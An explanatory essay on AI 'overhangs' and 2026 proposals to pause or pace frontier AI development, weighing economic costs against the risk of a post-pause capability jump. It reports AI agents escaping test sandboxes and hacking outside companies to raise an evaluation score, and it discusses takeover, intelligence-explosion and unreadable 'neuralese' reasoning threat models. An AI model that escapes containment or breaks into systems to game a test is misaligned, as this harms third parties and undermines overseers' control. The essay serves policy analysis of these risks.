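# Deployment overhang and proposals to pause frontier AI development

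## What a deployment overhang is and what a pause would stop

A deployment overhang is the gap between what existing AI models can do and what the economy uses them for. Fleurique Franke, a general practitioner in the Netherlands with two clinics and about 4,300 patients, has narrowed that gap in her own work using ChatGPT, a product on general sale. She set up customized versions that draft replies to patients from the national medical guidelines, and she checks and adapts each draft. She estimates that this saves a third of her time. She also has the model rewrite explanations for different reading levels and turn heart-disease protocols into checklists for nurses in training. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), which describes her work, doesn't give the number of doctors who do the same, but OpenAI uses her as an example because most users do far less with the models.

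In the second half of 2026, the heads of leading AI companies began to argue publicly for slowing the development of stronger models. If much of what today's models can do is unused, that should affect the decision whether to pause work on the next ones. People who agree on this still draw opposite conclusions, partly because "overhang" and "pause" each have several meanings.

### Three overhangs

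The deployment overhang (the backlog, for short) is the gap between what the frontier, meaning the most capable AI models in existence, can do and what AI is ordinarily used for. It grows when a company finishes a stronger model, even one it keeps in-house, and shrinks when a hospital or a tax office starts using an older one for new work.

A compute overhang is accumulated computing power that developers could immediately use to train or run much stronger AI if a limit were removed. If governments banned training runs above a certain size for two years while factories kept making chips, developers would own far more chips when the ban ended than when it began, and could use them all in one training run.

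An algorithmic overhang consists of known methods that would immediately make AI stronger if developers applied them. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, may have created a small one in November 2026. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but Lifland (2026) points out in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the company continued its research. Any better training method its staff find in those weeks will be ready when training begins.

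The backlog concerns what people do with existing models, whereas spare chips and untried methods affect how quickly stronger models could appear. A country could have a large backlog and no idle chips. How fast AI advances after a pause therefore depends mostly on the chips and methods. The catch-up share measures this rebound as the fraction of the progress missed during a pause that developers recover soon afterwards. A share of 0 means progress resumes where it stopped, and a share of 1 means it returns to the path it would have followed without a pause. If AI is six months behind that path shortly after a twelve-month pause ends, the share is one half.

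### Where the word comes from

By the end of 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI were both calling this backlog a "capability overhang". Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told start-up founders that year that they had a "gigantic" one to work with, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft CTO to AI startups stop waiting for better models*. His example was ChatGPT, which ran on a model that was already "pretty old" at launch. Microsoft credits Scott with the term and reports his warning that better models do not guarantee fast deployment, because the economics, governance and people's habits may not be ready for them. Satya Nadella, the company's chief executive, has instead written of a "model overhang". According to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Nadella argues AI's real problem isn't capability*, this covers abilities that users will unlock only later, through new ways of prompting, extra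 training or a better choice of task. His term is somewhat wider because it includes abilities that nobody has found yet.

OpenAI adopted the term "capability overhang" in December 2025. In *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, Simo made closing the gap the focus for the coming year. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said after the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that the concept had kept coming up there (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar*).

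OpenAI has defined the term in two ways. *Ending the Capability Overhang* defines it as the gap between what the tools can do and how typical users use them. *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines it as the gap between what the systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. A firm can close much of the first gap without closing any of the second, for example if its whole staff uses a chatbot every day to write unnecessary memos.

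OpenAI's account calls for some caution because the company sells the product it describes as underused, and it also offers governments its help in the same document. The document's main measure compares heavy users of ChatGPT with typical ones. OpenAI calls this an imperfect proxy because even heavy users do not reach the limit of what the models can do.

Some writers on AI safety have instead used "deployment overhang" to mean the number of copies of a finished model that existing chips could run. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. If, for illustration, a company trains a model on 100,000 chips and each copy needs ten, it could run 10,000 copies on the day training ends. This is a form of compute overhang, and it would exist even if every doctor in Europe worked as Franke does.

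### Two lags

OpenAI often compares AI to steam engines and semiconductors. These are general-purpose technologies, which most of the economy uses and which keep improving and prompting further inventions. The adoption lag of such a technology is the time from its first practical use until most of its eventual users have adopted it. The productivity lag is the time from that first use until output per worker visibly rises. The productivity lag can be much longer. For example, a law firm might buy AI for every lawyer within a year but take another ten to change how it staffs a case.

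### Four kinds of pause

"Pause" is used just as loosely. At least four measures are called pauses or closely resemble one, and they differ in whether they grow or shrink the backlog.

| Measure | What it stops | What goes on | Likely effect on the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pause | Training models more capable than those that exist | Use of existing models | Shrinks as users catch up |
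| Release pause | Offering new models to the public | Development inside the companies | Grows, because the public cannot follow the frontier |
| Research compute cap | Spending more than a set amount of computing power on making AI more capable | Research below the cap, and service to customers | Grows more slowly, or shrinks |
| Waiting period | Using a new model to build stronger ones, for a fixed time | Sale of the new model, and research with older ones | Grows more slowly, or shrinks |

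Anthropic now practices three of these in some form, and the press has mixed them up. Its training delay applies to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data. The company moved the start for its next model from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to improve its alignment (how well its behavior matches what people intend). StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces the passage announcing the delay, which contains nothing about release. Yet Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports the training delay under a headline about release, and Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, treats the two as the same.

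In a separate decision, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it can improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests. It also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring, a measure that doesn't fit neatly into any of the four types.

The newest idea is a waiting period. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes a 14-day version that Anthropic is trying out, in which the company finishes a model that "advances the frontier" and then waits before using it for research on more capable successors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggests that legislation set the period at 60 to 90 days and let an agency extend it. The measure is aimed at recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Taken far enough, this could produce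 an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in capability that occurs when AI does most of the research that improves AI. Lifland's group calls the same measure "deployment lags", a term unrelated to adoption lag.

A research compute cap targets the same process by limiting the computing power used for research instead of holding back particular models. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to caps but prefers to block the training or deployment of new models until their developers have matching safeguards. That amounts to a training pause with a condition for ending it. Lifland thinks caps are the more promising tool.

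### Danger that accumulates and danger that comes with each advance

State hazard is danger that builds up as long as a model of a given capability exists or is in use. If a model can help a criminal break into a bank's network, the criminal can use it on any day it is available, and someone may steal its weights as long as they are on a server. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a more capable model, whose properties nobody yet knows.

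An incident in July 2026 shows why people worry about steps in capability. OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a security evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The economic damage was minimal, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same disposition could take over the entire internet as a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

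Suppose, for illustration, that having models in use carries a 1% chance of disaster per year, that each advance carries a further 2%, and that developers make one advance a year. Four years of ordinary development then carry a risk of about 11%. A four-year training pause carries a risk of about 4%, because only the state hazard from models already in use remains.

But suppose development resumes after the pause and takes the same four steps over the next four years. By the time the fourth new model arrives, the total risk has reached about 15%, which is higher than with no pause, because the pause added four years of state hazard and removed none of the steps. To break even at that point, people would have to use the pause to cut the risk of each step from 2% to about 1%. If they cut it to 0.5%, the total would fall below 10%. So whether a pause looks safer depends a good deal on whether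 one adds up the risk to a fixed date or to a fixed level of capability, and on what people do during the pause.

### Who asked for what in 2026

On June 4, Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios. That falls short of calling for a pause, and so does most of what has followed.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies ask the US government to support international work on the technical and institutional tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. The signatories argue that companies may be close to automating AI research, that society may need the option of more time, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. The statement sets no date, threshold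 or length for a slowdown. Some signatories went further in personal comments, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

Amodei writes in a September essay that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The proposal's first step is to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The second is to set common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies, and the third is to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models were then too weak to misbehave in ways that alignment researchers could learn from, so nobody could have done much with the time. Amodei argues that an extra year or two spent on alignment could now greatly reduce the risk.

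*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", on the grounds that authoritarian states must not reach powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. The essay nonetheless calls for a slowdown and outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (the waiting period), and pacing of the whole frontier. Besides the delays already described, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and Nolan reports that more than 100 others are to follow. The evaluators now working inside the company include METR, SecureBio and Accenture.

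OpenAI published its own proposal the same day, *People must remain in control of the future* (2026). In it, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but ask for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve, and passing each threshold would require a demonstration of sufficient safeguards. They suggest perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the measure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the post leaves open where the first limit should sit, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that ignored the rules. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in a piece also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of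 saying there are no limits. That seems a little unfair, since the scheme could bind once a number was set, but nobody has set one. OpenAI has also halted some of its own work. Altman said the July break-in forced the company to pause model training, and it says it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a training sandbox.

Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland calls for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if that failed and China was set on racing regardless, and then as slowly as the US could manage without losing its lead. He and Amodei disagree about how much time safety needs. Amodei hopes for a lot from a year or two, while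 Lifland thinks that very low risk requires many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows. In the group's model, Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

These authors want time mainly for safety research and for building controls. Altman has come closest to discussing the backlog, saying on a podcast that development may need pacing so that society has time to "harden around some of these new capability levels".

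### Cheap and safe

People connect the backlog to a pause in four ways. Some hold that a pause would sacrifice little, because existing models could still yield years of gains. Others expect chips and methods to accumulate during a pause and cause a dangerous jump in capabilities when it ends. A third group thinks a pause is unnecessary because slow adoption already gives society the time a pause is meant to provide. A fourth says adoption has no bearing on the main danger, which arises inside the companies before the public has used a model.

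A pause could require people to forgo little medicine, output or convenience and still be unsafe. Its safety depends on whether it lowers the total danger, both during the pause and after it. For example, a two-year training pause might cost the economy almost nothing, because firms would still be learning to use the old models, but end with developers putting two years' worth of new chips into a single training run.

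## The view that a backlog makes a pause cheap

The argument that a pause would cost little has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Existing models could yield years of further gains.
2. Slow adoption holds those gains back, and a lack of stronger models does not.
3. Adoption can continue during a pause.
4. So a pause gives up little in the near term.

### The "AI summer" of 2023

An early version of this view appears in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. The letter called on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 31,000 people have signed it. Most of the letter is about danger. Only the last paragraph addresses what a pause would give up, promising an "AI summer" in which people enjoy the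 rewards of existing systems and society gets a chance to adapt.

The Future of Life Institute stated the third premise explicitly. Its letter does not ask for a pause on AI development in general, and its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) adds that systems already on the market could stay in use. Only a handful of developers would have had to stop anything. But the Institute did not estimate the rewards, and nobody found out what they would have been, because no company paused. Max Tegmark, who organized the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he hadn't expected it to stop the companies, which he thought were locked in a "race to the bottom".

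### Mollick's version

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who studies how people use AI at work, has made the first premise much more concrete. In *The Present Future*, Mollick (2024) argued that existing systems would change work well before anyone built a superintelligence. At the end of 2025 he told Knowledge at Wharton, the school's publication: "We could stop with AI development today and have 10 years of disruption". In a March 2026 post on X, quoted in gentic.news' *The AI Plateau* (2026), he wrote that existing models, even with their current limitations, would transform a substantial portion of white-collar work, "often unrecognizably", over the next five to ten years as people worked out how to use them in each industry.

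In the Wharton interview, Mollick was contrasting AI, which about a billion people already used, with quantum computing, which is still experimental. He was not asking for a pause. He also spoke of disruption and transformation, which are not quite the same as gains, since a firm that replaces half its staff with a chatbot has also transformed its work.

### What the second premise has to mean

Even if everything Mollick says is true, a pause could still sacrifice large economic gains. The economy gets the gains from existing models with or without a pause, but a pause gives up whatever stronger models would have added. A large backlog makes that loss small only if it would have kept people from using the stronger models anyway.

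Suppose a hospital can introduce two AI tools a year and has a list of ten that today's models could run. A stronger model would lengthen the list, but the hospital would still introduce only two tools a year. After a one-year pause, it would still have eight left to introduce, so it would have lost almost nothing.

Now suppose that the hospital can work on any number of tools at once, but each takes five years to introduce. A one-year pause then delays by a year every tool that depends on a later model. The hospital loses as much as it would if it adopted new tools instantly, but five years later. Adoption is slow in both cases, but the loss stays small in the long run only if the hospital is limited in how many tools it can work on at once. Without that limit, it is small only in the near term.

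Even the first hospital could lose something from a pause. A new model might make possible a tool useful enough to go straight to the top of the list. The model might also speed up the hospital, for example by making so few mistakes that doctors no longer need to check every draft.

Mollick (2026), in *The Organizational AI Gap*, relays accounts from executives that sound more like the first hospital. They say that almost every company that has adopted AI aggressively has a few teams of two or three people who have become ten to a hundred times more productive than they were a year ago. The result has been political infighting and confusion about how to coordinate work, with no company-wide boom. Mollick has not measured any of this, but the accounts describe organizations that can't absorb what they already have. He puts much of the blame on the products, which serve one person at a time,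 so a company of 10,000 people ends up with 10,000 private AI accounts.

Better products could fix some of that without a stronger model. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) repeats his earlier judgment that Claude Opus 4.5 was compelling in late 2025 less because of the new model than because of changes to its harness, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work. Companies could keep improving harnesses during a training pause. A pause that also stopped product development would sacrifice considerably more.

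### Who wants a slowdown

Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argues that models have improved so quickly that several overhangs have formed, and that slower improvement would reduce them. He thinks a slowdown would suit the leading AI companies, although he believes their concern about safety is real. But he rejects the case for pacing because he doubts anyone can foresee the future and trusts people to figure things out along the way.

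Others have come to similar views from the business side. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, offers the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race to build the most capable models may not be the best sales pitch. A slower frontier could help customers. A law firm that has spent six months testing one model on its contracts has to repeat much of that work when it switches to the next, and it may put off starting if it expects a better model by spring.

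A blog post, *We Should Slow Down* (2026), favors slowing down for a reason close to the Institute's: rapid change will strain already fragile social institutions, and people need a chance to adapt. This argument is more about coping with AI than profiting from it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, also worries that AI is moving too fast for institutions, but calls it a blunder to halt progress and resume later in a worse position. He is more sympathetic to pacing, which he describes as choosing how fast development proceeds, though he complains that nobody knows what it would mean in practice.

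The proposal that best fits the third premise comes from the AI Futures Project, Lifland's forecasting group. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies move computing power from research on making AI more capable to safety research and serving customers. In their example, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's computing power to 19%, while serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Users would have well over twice as much computing power as before, so adoption could speed up. Larsen and Dean want this mainly because they fear an AI takeover. Most of the evidence used to argue that a backlog would keep the losses from a pause small comes from people who aren't asking for a pause.

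### What the companies concede

OpenAI, which spends enormous sums on improving capabilities, supplies some of that evidence. The heise online article *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* quotes OpenAI's report on the capability overhang, in which the company concedes that "improved capabilities alone do not lead to productivity benefits or economic impact". That is close to the second premise.

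OpenAI concludes that people should use AI more. In *How countries can end the capability overhang*, Osborne (2026) warns that a few countries will pull ahead while others fall behind in ways that may be hard to reverse. Osborne runs OpenAI's program for governments, which offers help with schools, health, cybersecurity and disaster response. OpenAI also wants every person, business and country to have access to computing power, because it expects more computing power to make AI more useful.

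A government could do nearly all of this during a training pause. To dispute that a pause would sacrifice little, OpenAI would have to argue that stronger models will soon add a lot, even for customers who have barely begun to use the current ones. The overhang is not evidence for that claim, though OpenAI may well believe it.

OpenAI's statements are more credible on the second premise, that better models aren't enough, than on the first. It has a product to sell, which gives it a reason to assert the first premise, but a company raising money for its next model has less reason to assert the second.

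### Medicines and discoveries

The backlog is mostly ordinary work, such as drafting, checking, coding and answering customers. The most valuable uses of AI may be discoveries that older models can't make, however well people are trained to use them. According to Mollick, a mathematician working with Anthropic's newest model proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in November 2026, when betting markets expected a proof in 2035. Wider use of GPT-4 seems very unlikely to have produced that proof.

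If medicine works the same way, some people will die because of a delay. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

The past three years also provide an argument against a long pause. Thompson dates the rise of AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, to the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025. If the AI summer had lasted from 2023 until now, those agents would not exist, and neither would most of the backlog that people now cite as a reason to pause.

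Supporters of a pause can reply that it need not cover medicine. The Future of Life Institute suggested applying its pause to training runs above some threshold of computing power, and many specialized drug-design models would fall well below a threshold set for frontier models. That exemption carries a risk, since the Institute's own example of misuse is a drug-design model that researchers showed could generate new biochemical weapons. A new drug also has to go through laboratories and clinical trials. If these already have more promising candidates than they can test, an extra candidate joins a queue, as at the first hospital, and finding it a year later makes little difference to patients. If they have spare capacity, patients wait the full extra year.

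This reply holds for a pause of months and for drugs that specialized models can find, but not for discoveries that need a general model stronger than any that now exists. Nobody knows how many such discoveries there are. Amodei expects a great many and still wants to slow down because he thinks the danger justifies it, which is a different argument from saying that little would be lost.

### Pausing alone

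A pause by one developer can cost the economy little and still ruin that developer, because customers can buy a better model from a rival that continues. Anthropic, Amodei's company, has said that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

The backlog slightly reduces a developer's risk of losing customers during a pause. A customer who uses a tenth of what a model can do has no pressing reason to switch to a stronger one, and Simo expects the leader in AI to be the company that turns research into useful products. But programmers and other heavy users do notice the difference, and losing them would hurt a developer most.

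The best reply is that companies should slow down together. The Future of Life Institute argued in 2023 that if all of them committed publicly, each would face less pressure. Amodei now says that coordinated pacing would give developers time without losing them their commercial advantage, although some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably. He adds that Anthropic was in the lead at the time and preparing to go public. A slowdown that bound everyone would help preserve that lead, so its rivals have some reason to check whether the terms favor Anthropic.

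For a country the calculation is different, because most of the economic benefit comes from using AI. If the United States stopped training stronger models but kept adopting existing ones, it could keep much of its near-term growth, but it would risk its lead and whatever military and political power comes with it. The number of firms using chatbots has little bearing on whether that risk is worth taking. The Institute argued in 2023 that six months is too short for others to catch up, but that argument doesn't apply to a pause of several years. Amodei rejects a pause partly because of the risk to the country's lead. The pause that Lifland wants could end if talks with China failed, which limits how much of the lead is at risk.

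### Data centers and investors

Investors have financed data centers on the expectation that AI will keep improving. *We Should Slow Down* describes the two leading companies as driven by competition and by the need to pay off debts and justify their valuations. According to Karpf, Anthropic has been boasting of a total addressable market of $30 trillion, the revenue it could earn if it won every possible customer. Anthropic presumably expects to need better models to earn that much. If a pause convinced investors that they had overpaid, they might stop funding construction, and the economy would lose that spending even if every office kept using AI as before.

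Thompson, who opposes pacing, provides a good answer. He argues that agents need so much computing power that the world needs all the data centers under construction. If he is right, the data centers would justify their cost by running existing models for more people. Larsen and Dean's proposal would shift chips toward that use. It is less certain that customers would pay enough to cover the debts, since many of them are the same organizations that are struggling to use the AI they already have.

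Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of its training delay and waiting period, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). A morning's reaction to a six-week delay is very weak evidence of how investors would react to a two-year pause, but they evidently don't treat every slowdown as bad news.

A fall in share prices would not in itself reduce what the economy produces, and much of the fall would reflect lower expectations of profits years from now. Debt is the more serious danger because lenders who had financed half-finished data centers could pass their losses on to other borrowers. Continuing construction avoids this danger but leaves a compute overhang at the end of the pause.

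## The view that a pause stores up a sudden jump

One common objection to pausing is that it would only postpone change and then compress it into a few weeks.

The objection covers two kinds of jump. In a capability jump, AI itself improves suddenly because chips and methods accumulate during the pause and developers use them all as soon as it ends. In an adoption jump, AI may improve steadily, but the economy changes suddenly because firms skip the tedious work of integrating today's models and then adopt a later model that works like a remote employee. Either jump can happen without the other. For example, a company could build a vastly stronger model in a week while most dentists still kept paper records.

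### A jump in adoption

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted a sudden jump in AI adoption, which he called a "sonic boom". The chatbots of the time were awkward for firms to use because firms had to redesign work and build software around them. Aschenbrenner expected that within a few years AI would need almost none of this and would join a company like a new hire, messaging colleagues and finishing long projects by itself. If developers built such a system before most firms had integrated the weaker models, those firms would go straight from using very little AI to using a great deal.

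This was a forecast about AI in general, not an argument about pausing. Its implications for a pause depend on the kind of pause and on what firms do during it.

Suppose the remote employee could do 60% of a country's office work, and that firms use AI for 5% of that work today, rising by 5 percentage points a year. If the new model arrives in two years, firms will be at 15% and face a jump of 45 points. If a training pause delays it by another two years, they will be at 25% and face a jump of 35 points. The pause shrinks the jump because firms keep expanding their use of existing models in the meantime.

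A release pause can enlarge the jump. Suppose the developer finishes the remote employee on time but keeps it in-house for two years, improving it until it can do 80% of office work. Firms are again at 25% when they get it, so the jump is 55 points.

Firms might also stop adapting. A bank that expects AI to be able to do a remote employee's job next year has little reason to spend this year's budget connecting a chatbot to its records. A long pause with a fixed end date would give the bank a reason to start, but one that governments renewed every few months might keep it waiting throughout.

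Even in the favorable case, firms would adjust to only part of the change during a short pause. In a July 2026 interview written up by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said he thought AI frozen at its current level would still transform the economy about as much as the internet did, over some 20 years. At that pace, firms would make perhaps a tenth of the adjustment in a two-year pause.

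There are also reasons to doubt the boom itself. An AI working as a remote employee would need someone to assign its work, decide which files it may open and answer for its mistakes. Better AI would remove some of the friction that Mollick's executives describe, but a firm of 500 people would struggle to absorb 5,000 excellent new workers in a month, human or AI.

### Why stored chips matter

The capability jump is more dangerous because it could happen inside one company before anyone else could react. The usual mechanism is an intelligence explosion. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner imagines that AI can do the job of an AI researcher, so a leading company that employs a few hundred human researchers has more than 100,000 times as many AI ones. He thinks they could raise "effective compute", which counts better methods as if they were extra chips, by at least five orders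 of magnitude (factors of ten) in a year. In 2024, algorithmic progress was adding about half an order of magnitude a year, so at that rate the same gain would take a decade.

The number of automated researchers a company can run and the number of experiments they can try both depend on its chips. Chips also matter a great deal without an intelligence explosion. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analyzed 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025 and found that greater training compute explains 80–90% of the differences in performance at the frontier. They compared models built in ordinary conditions, so their result doesn't show exactly what a company would gain from a sudden hundredfold increase in compute, but it makes it hard to believe that a large stock of idle chips would be harmless.

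### Plan A

The most detailed plan for living with such a stock comes from people who want a slowdown. On July 9, 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and four co-authors published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project presents this course, which it calls Plan A, as a recommendation and not a prediction. It assumes that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments did not act.

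In the scenario, the two countries make a deal in 2029. Companies must publish their AI research, and dozens of them around the world catch up with the frontier. An international Consortium decides which new algorithms are too dangerous to use. The deal holds back software progress just as an intelligence explosion is about to begin. But computing power keeps growing, and most further improvement in AI comes from larger training runs.

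The extra chips are partly for safety. With plenty of computing power, a company can run a very large model that reasons in readable text, so people can check its thinking. A company short of chips would be more tempted to use "neuralese", in which a smaller model reasons in strings of numbers that people can't read.

### Dry tinder

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that this remedy could make the danger much worse. He compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire at its gates, then puts up enormous tinder buildings to study the fire. He warns that if the deal breaks down, the explosion it postponed will start with far more chips.

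His arithmetic uses two of the AI Futures Project's own estimates. The project estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power will multiply by about 5 each year from 2030 to 2033 (0.7 orders of magnitude), and by about 1.3 to 2 each year from 2034 to 2040 (0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude). It also estimates that each tenfold rise in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast.

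Three years of growth at 0.7 orders of magnitude a year add up to 2.1, which Davidson rounds to two. The stock of computing power is then 100 times as large at the start of 2033, and an explosion would go 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast, so one that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks. Another year at 0.7 and six years at 0.2 add 1.9 more orders, for a total of four by 2040. The stock is then 10,000 times its original size, and the same explosion would go about 600 times as fast (5^4 = 625) and take less than a day.

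The 2040 figure depends heavily on the growth rate in the later, slower years. The speed-up is about 240-fold at 0.1 orders of magnitude a year and about 1,600-fold at 0.3.

Plan A also assumes unusually rapid construction. According to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, published by the research group Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The total stock may grow at a different rate, but if it grew at this one, a three-year pause would multiply it by about 16 and make an explosion about seven times as fast. By the same rule, a one-year pause would nearly double the speed, and Anthropic's six-week delay would increase it by about 8%. Davidson's figures are therefore not an argument against pauses of a few weeks.

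Methods accumulate as well. Under Plan A, companies publish algorithms that the Consortium may then ban, so anyone who broke the deal could start using many banned techniques almost immediately. More chips could make some of those techniques more valuable. Davidson gives a made-up example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) of a technique that makes a small training run only 1.1 times as efficient but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Researchers might test such a technique during a pause, find it disappointing, and learn its value only when someone tried it on the new data centers.

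More projects also become able to start an intelligence explosion as more companies and countries acquire the chips and methods. Davidson thinks a single project that started one in secret could have superintelligence within a week. A government that suspected a rival of preparing to do this would be tempted to do it first.

Chips that serve customers could contribute to a sudden jump after a pause. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year, which they consider too little unless governments use the time to set up something more durable. If the cap lapsed, a company could very quickly shift computing power from customers back to research, including any chips it had added during the cap to meet new demand. Faster adoption during a pause could therefore fund more chips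 and so enlarge the compute overhang.

### Research that more chips can't speed up

One objection to Davidson's figures is that some research steps take a fixed time, however many chips a company has. If two experiments take a week each and the second depends on the result of the first, they take two weeks in total. The fivefold estimate already allows for some of this, since it assumes that ten times the chips gives less than ten times the speed. But it assumes the same fivefold speedup from every tenfold increase in chips, even though the fixed steps take up a growing share of the time as everything else gets faster.

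Suppose that a tenth of a one-year explosion consists of steps that can't be shortened, and that the rest speeds up as Davidson calculates.

| Growth in computing power | Calculated speed-up | Length of a one-year explosion | Length with a tenth fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year at 2.5 times a year | 1.9 times | 6 months | 7 months |
| Three years at 2.5 times a year | 7 times | 8 weeks | 12 weeks |
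| Plan A until 2033 | 25 times | 2 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Plan A until 2040 | 625 times | 14 hours | 5 weeks |

The single-day explosion disappears, along with most of the difference between 2033 and 2040. But five weeks is very little time for two governments to notice an explosion, agree on what is happening and stop it. Automated researchers might also find ways around some of the fixed steps. The objection is a good reason to distrust the figure of 600, but a much weaker reason to worry less about a large stock of chips.

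### Threatening to destroy the chips

The AI Futures Project knew about the problem, which Davidson had raised when commenting on a draft. Its answer is mutually assured compute destruction, in which each country can destroy the other's data centers if the deal breaks down. The United States would put almost all of its data centers in Mongolia, where China could easily attack them, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep running. If China caught the United States cheating, it could stop the messages and destroy the data centers.

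The plan faces an obvious political difficulty. Kyle Corbitt, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, can't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centers on the grounds that Canada is a soft target. Mowshowitz doesn't think this is an especially hard part of the plan if the economics work out.

Davidson worries more about whether anyone would carry out the threat. The attack would have to work within days, against an opponent who might have tampered with the monitoring equipment and disabled the shutdown mechanism. The cheating country could also copy its weights and new methods elsewhere before the bombing. If Europe had reached the frontier, its data centers might be within reach of China but not the United States, so the United States would have to rely on China to stop a European intelligence explosion.

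Nuclear deterrence is a poor precedent for Plan A. A country refrains from a nuclear attack because it knows the other side would retaliate. By the same logic, China would refrain from destroying American data centers because the United States would then destroy China's. Plan A works only if China is willing to lose its own data centers to stop a rival that has already pulled ahead.

China would also come out of the exchange weaker. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power in 2040 and China has 20%. Each country also keeps some chips in "cold storage", safe from the threat, in proportion to its share before the deal, which was 80% for the United States and 8% for China. Destroying everything else would cut China's computing power from a bit more than half of America's to a tenth.

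Davidson concludes that enforcement would mean destroying most of the physical economy, because a country that still had its chip factories could quickly rebuild its data centers, and one with billions of robots could rebuild the factories. Davidson also notes that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls on its chips. It's hard to imagine a president ordering such destruction within a few days because of a suspected violation. Davidson's possible fix is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers without human approval, but this would require a great deal of trust in AI, and a lack of that trust is the reason for the treaty.

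### How dangerous is the alternative?

Even if the threats failed, Plan A could still be worth trying. Davidson concedes that if an intelligence explosion in 2030 were already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times as fast could hardly make things worse. The build-up during a pause matters much more to someone who thinks the ordinary path is fairly safe, particularly if a shortage of chips would otherwise have prevented an explosion, because the pause could then cause the event it was meant to prevent.

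Suppose the deal has an even chance of breaking down and the risk of disaster is 5% if it holds. If the risk is 90% without a deal and 99% after a breakdown, Plan A cuts the risk from 90% to 52%. But if the risk is 10% without a deal and 50% after a breakdown, Plan A raises it from 10% to about 28%. In that second case, the deal would lower the risk only if its chance of breaking down were below about 11%.

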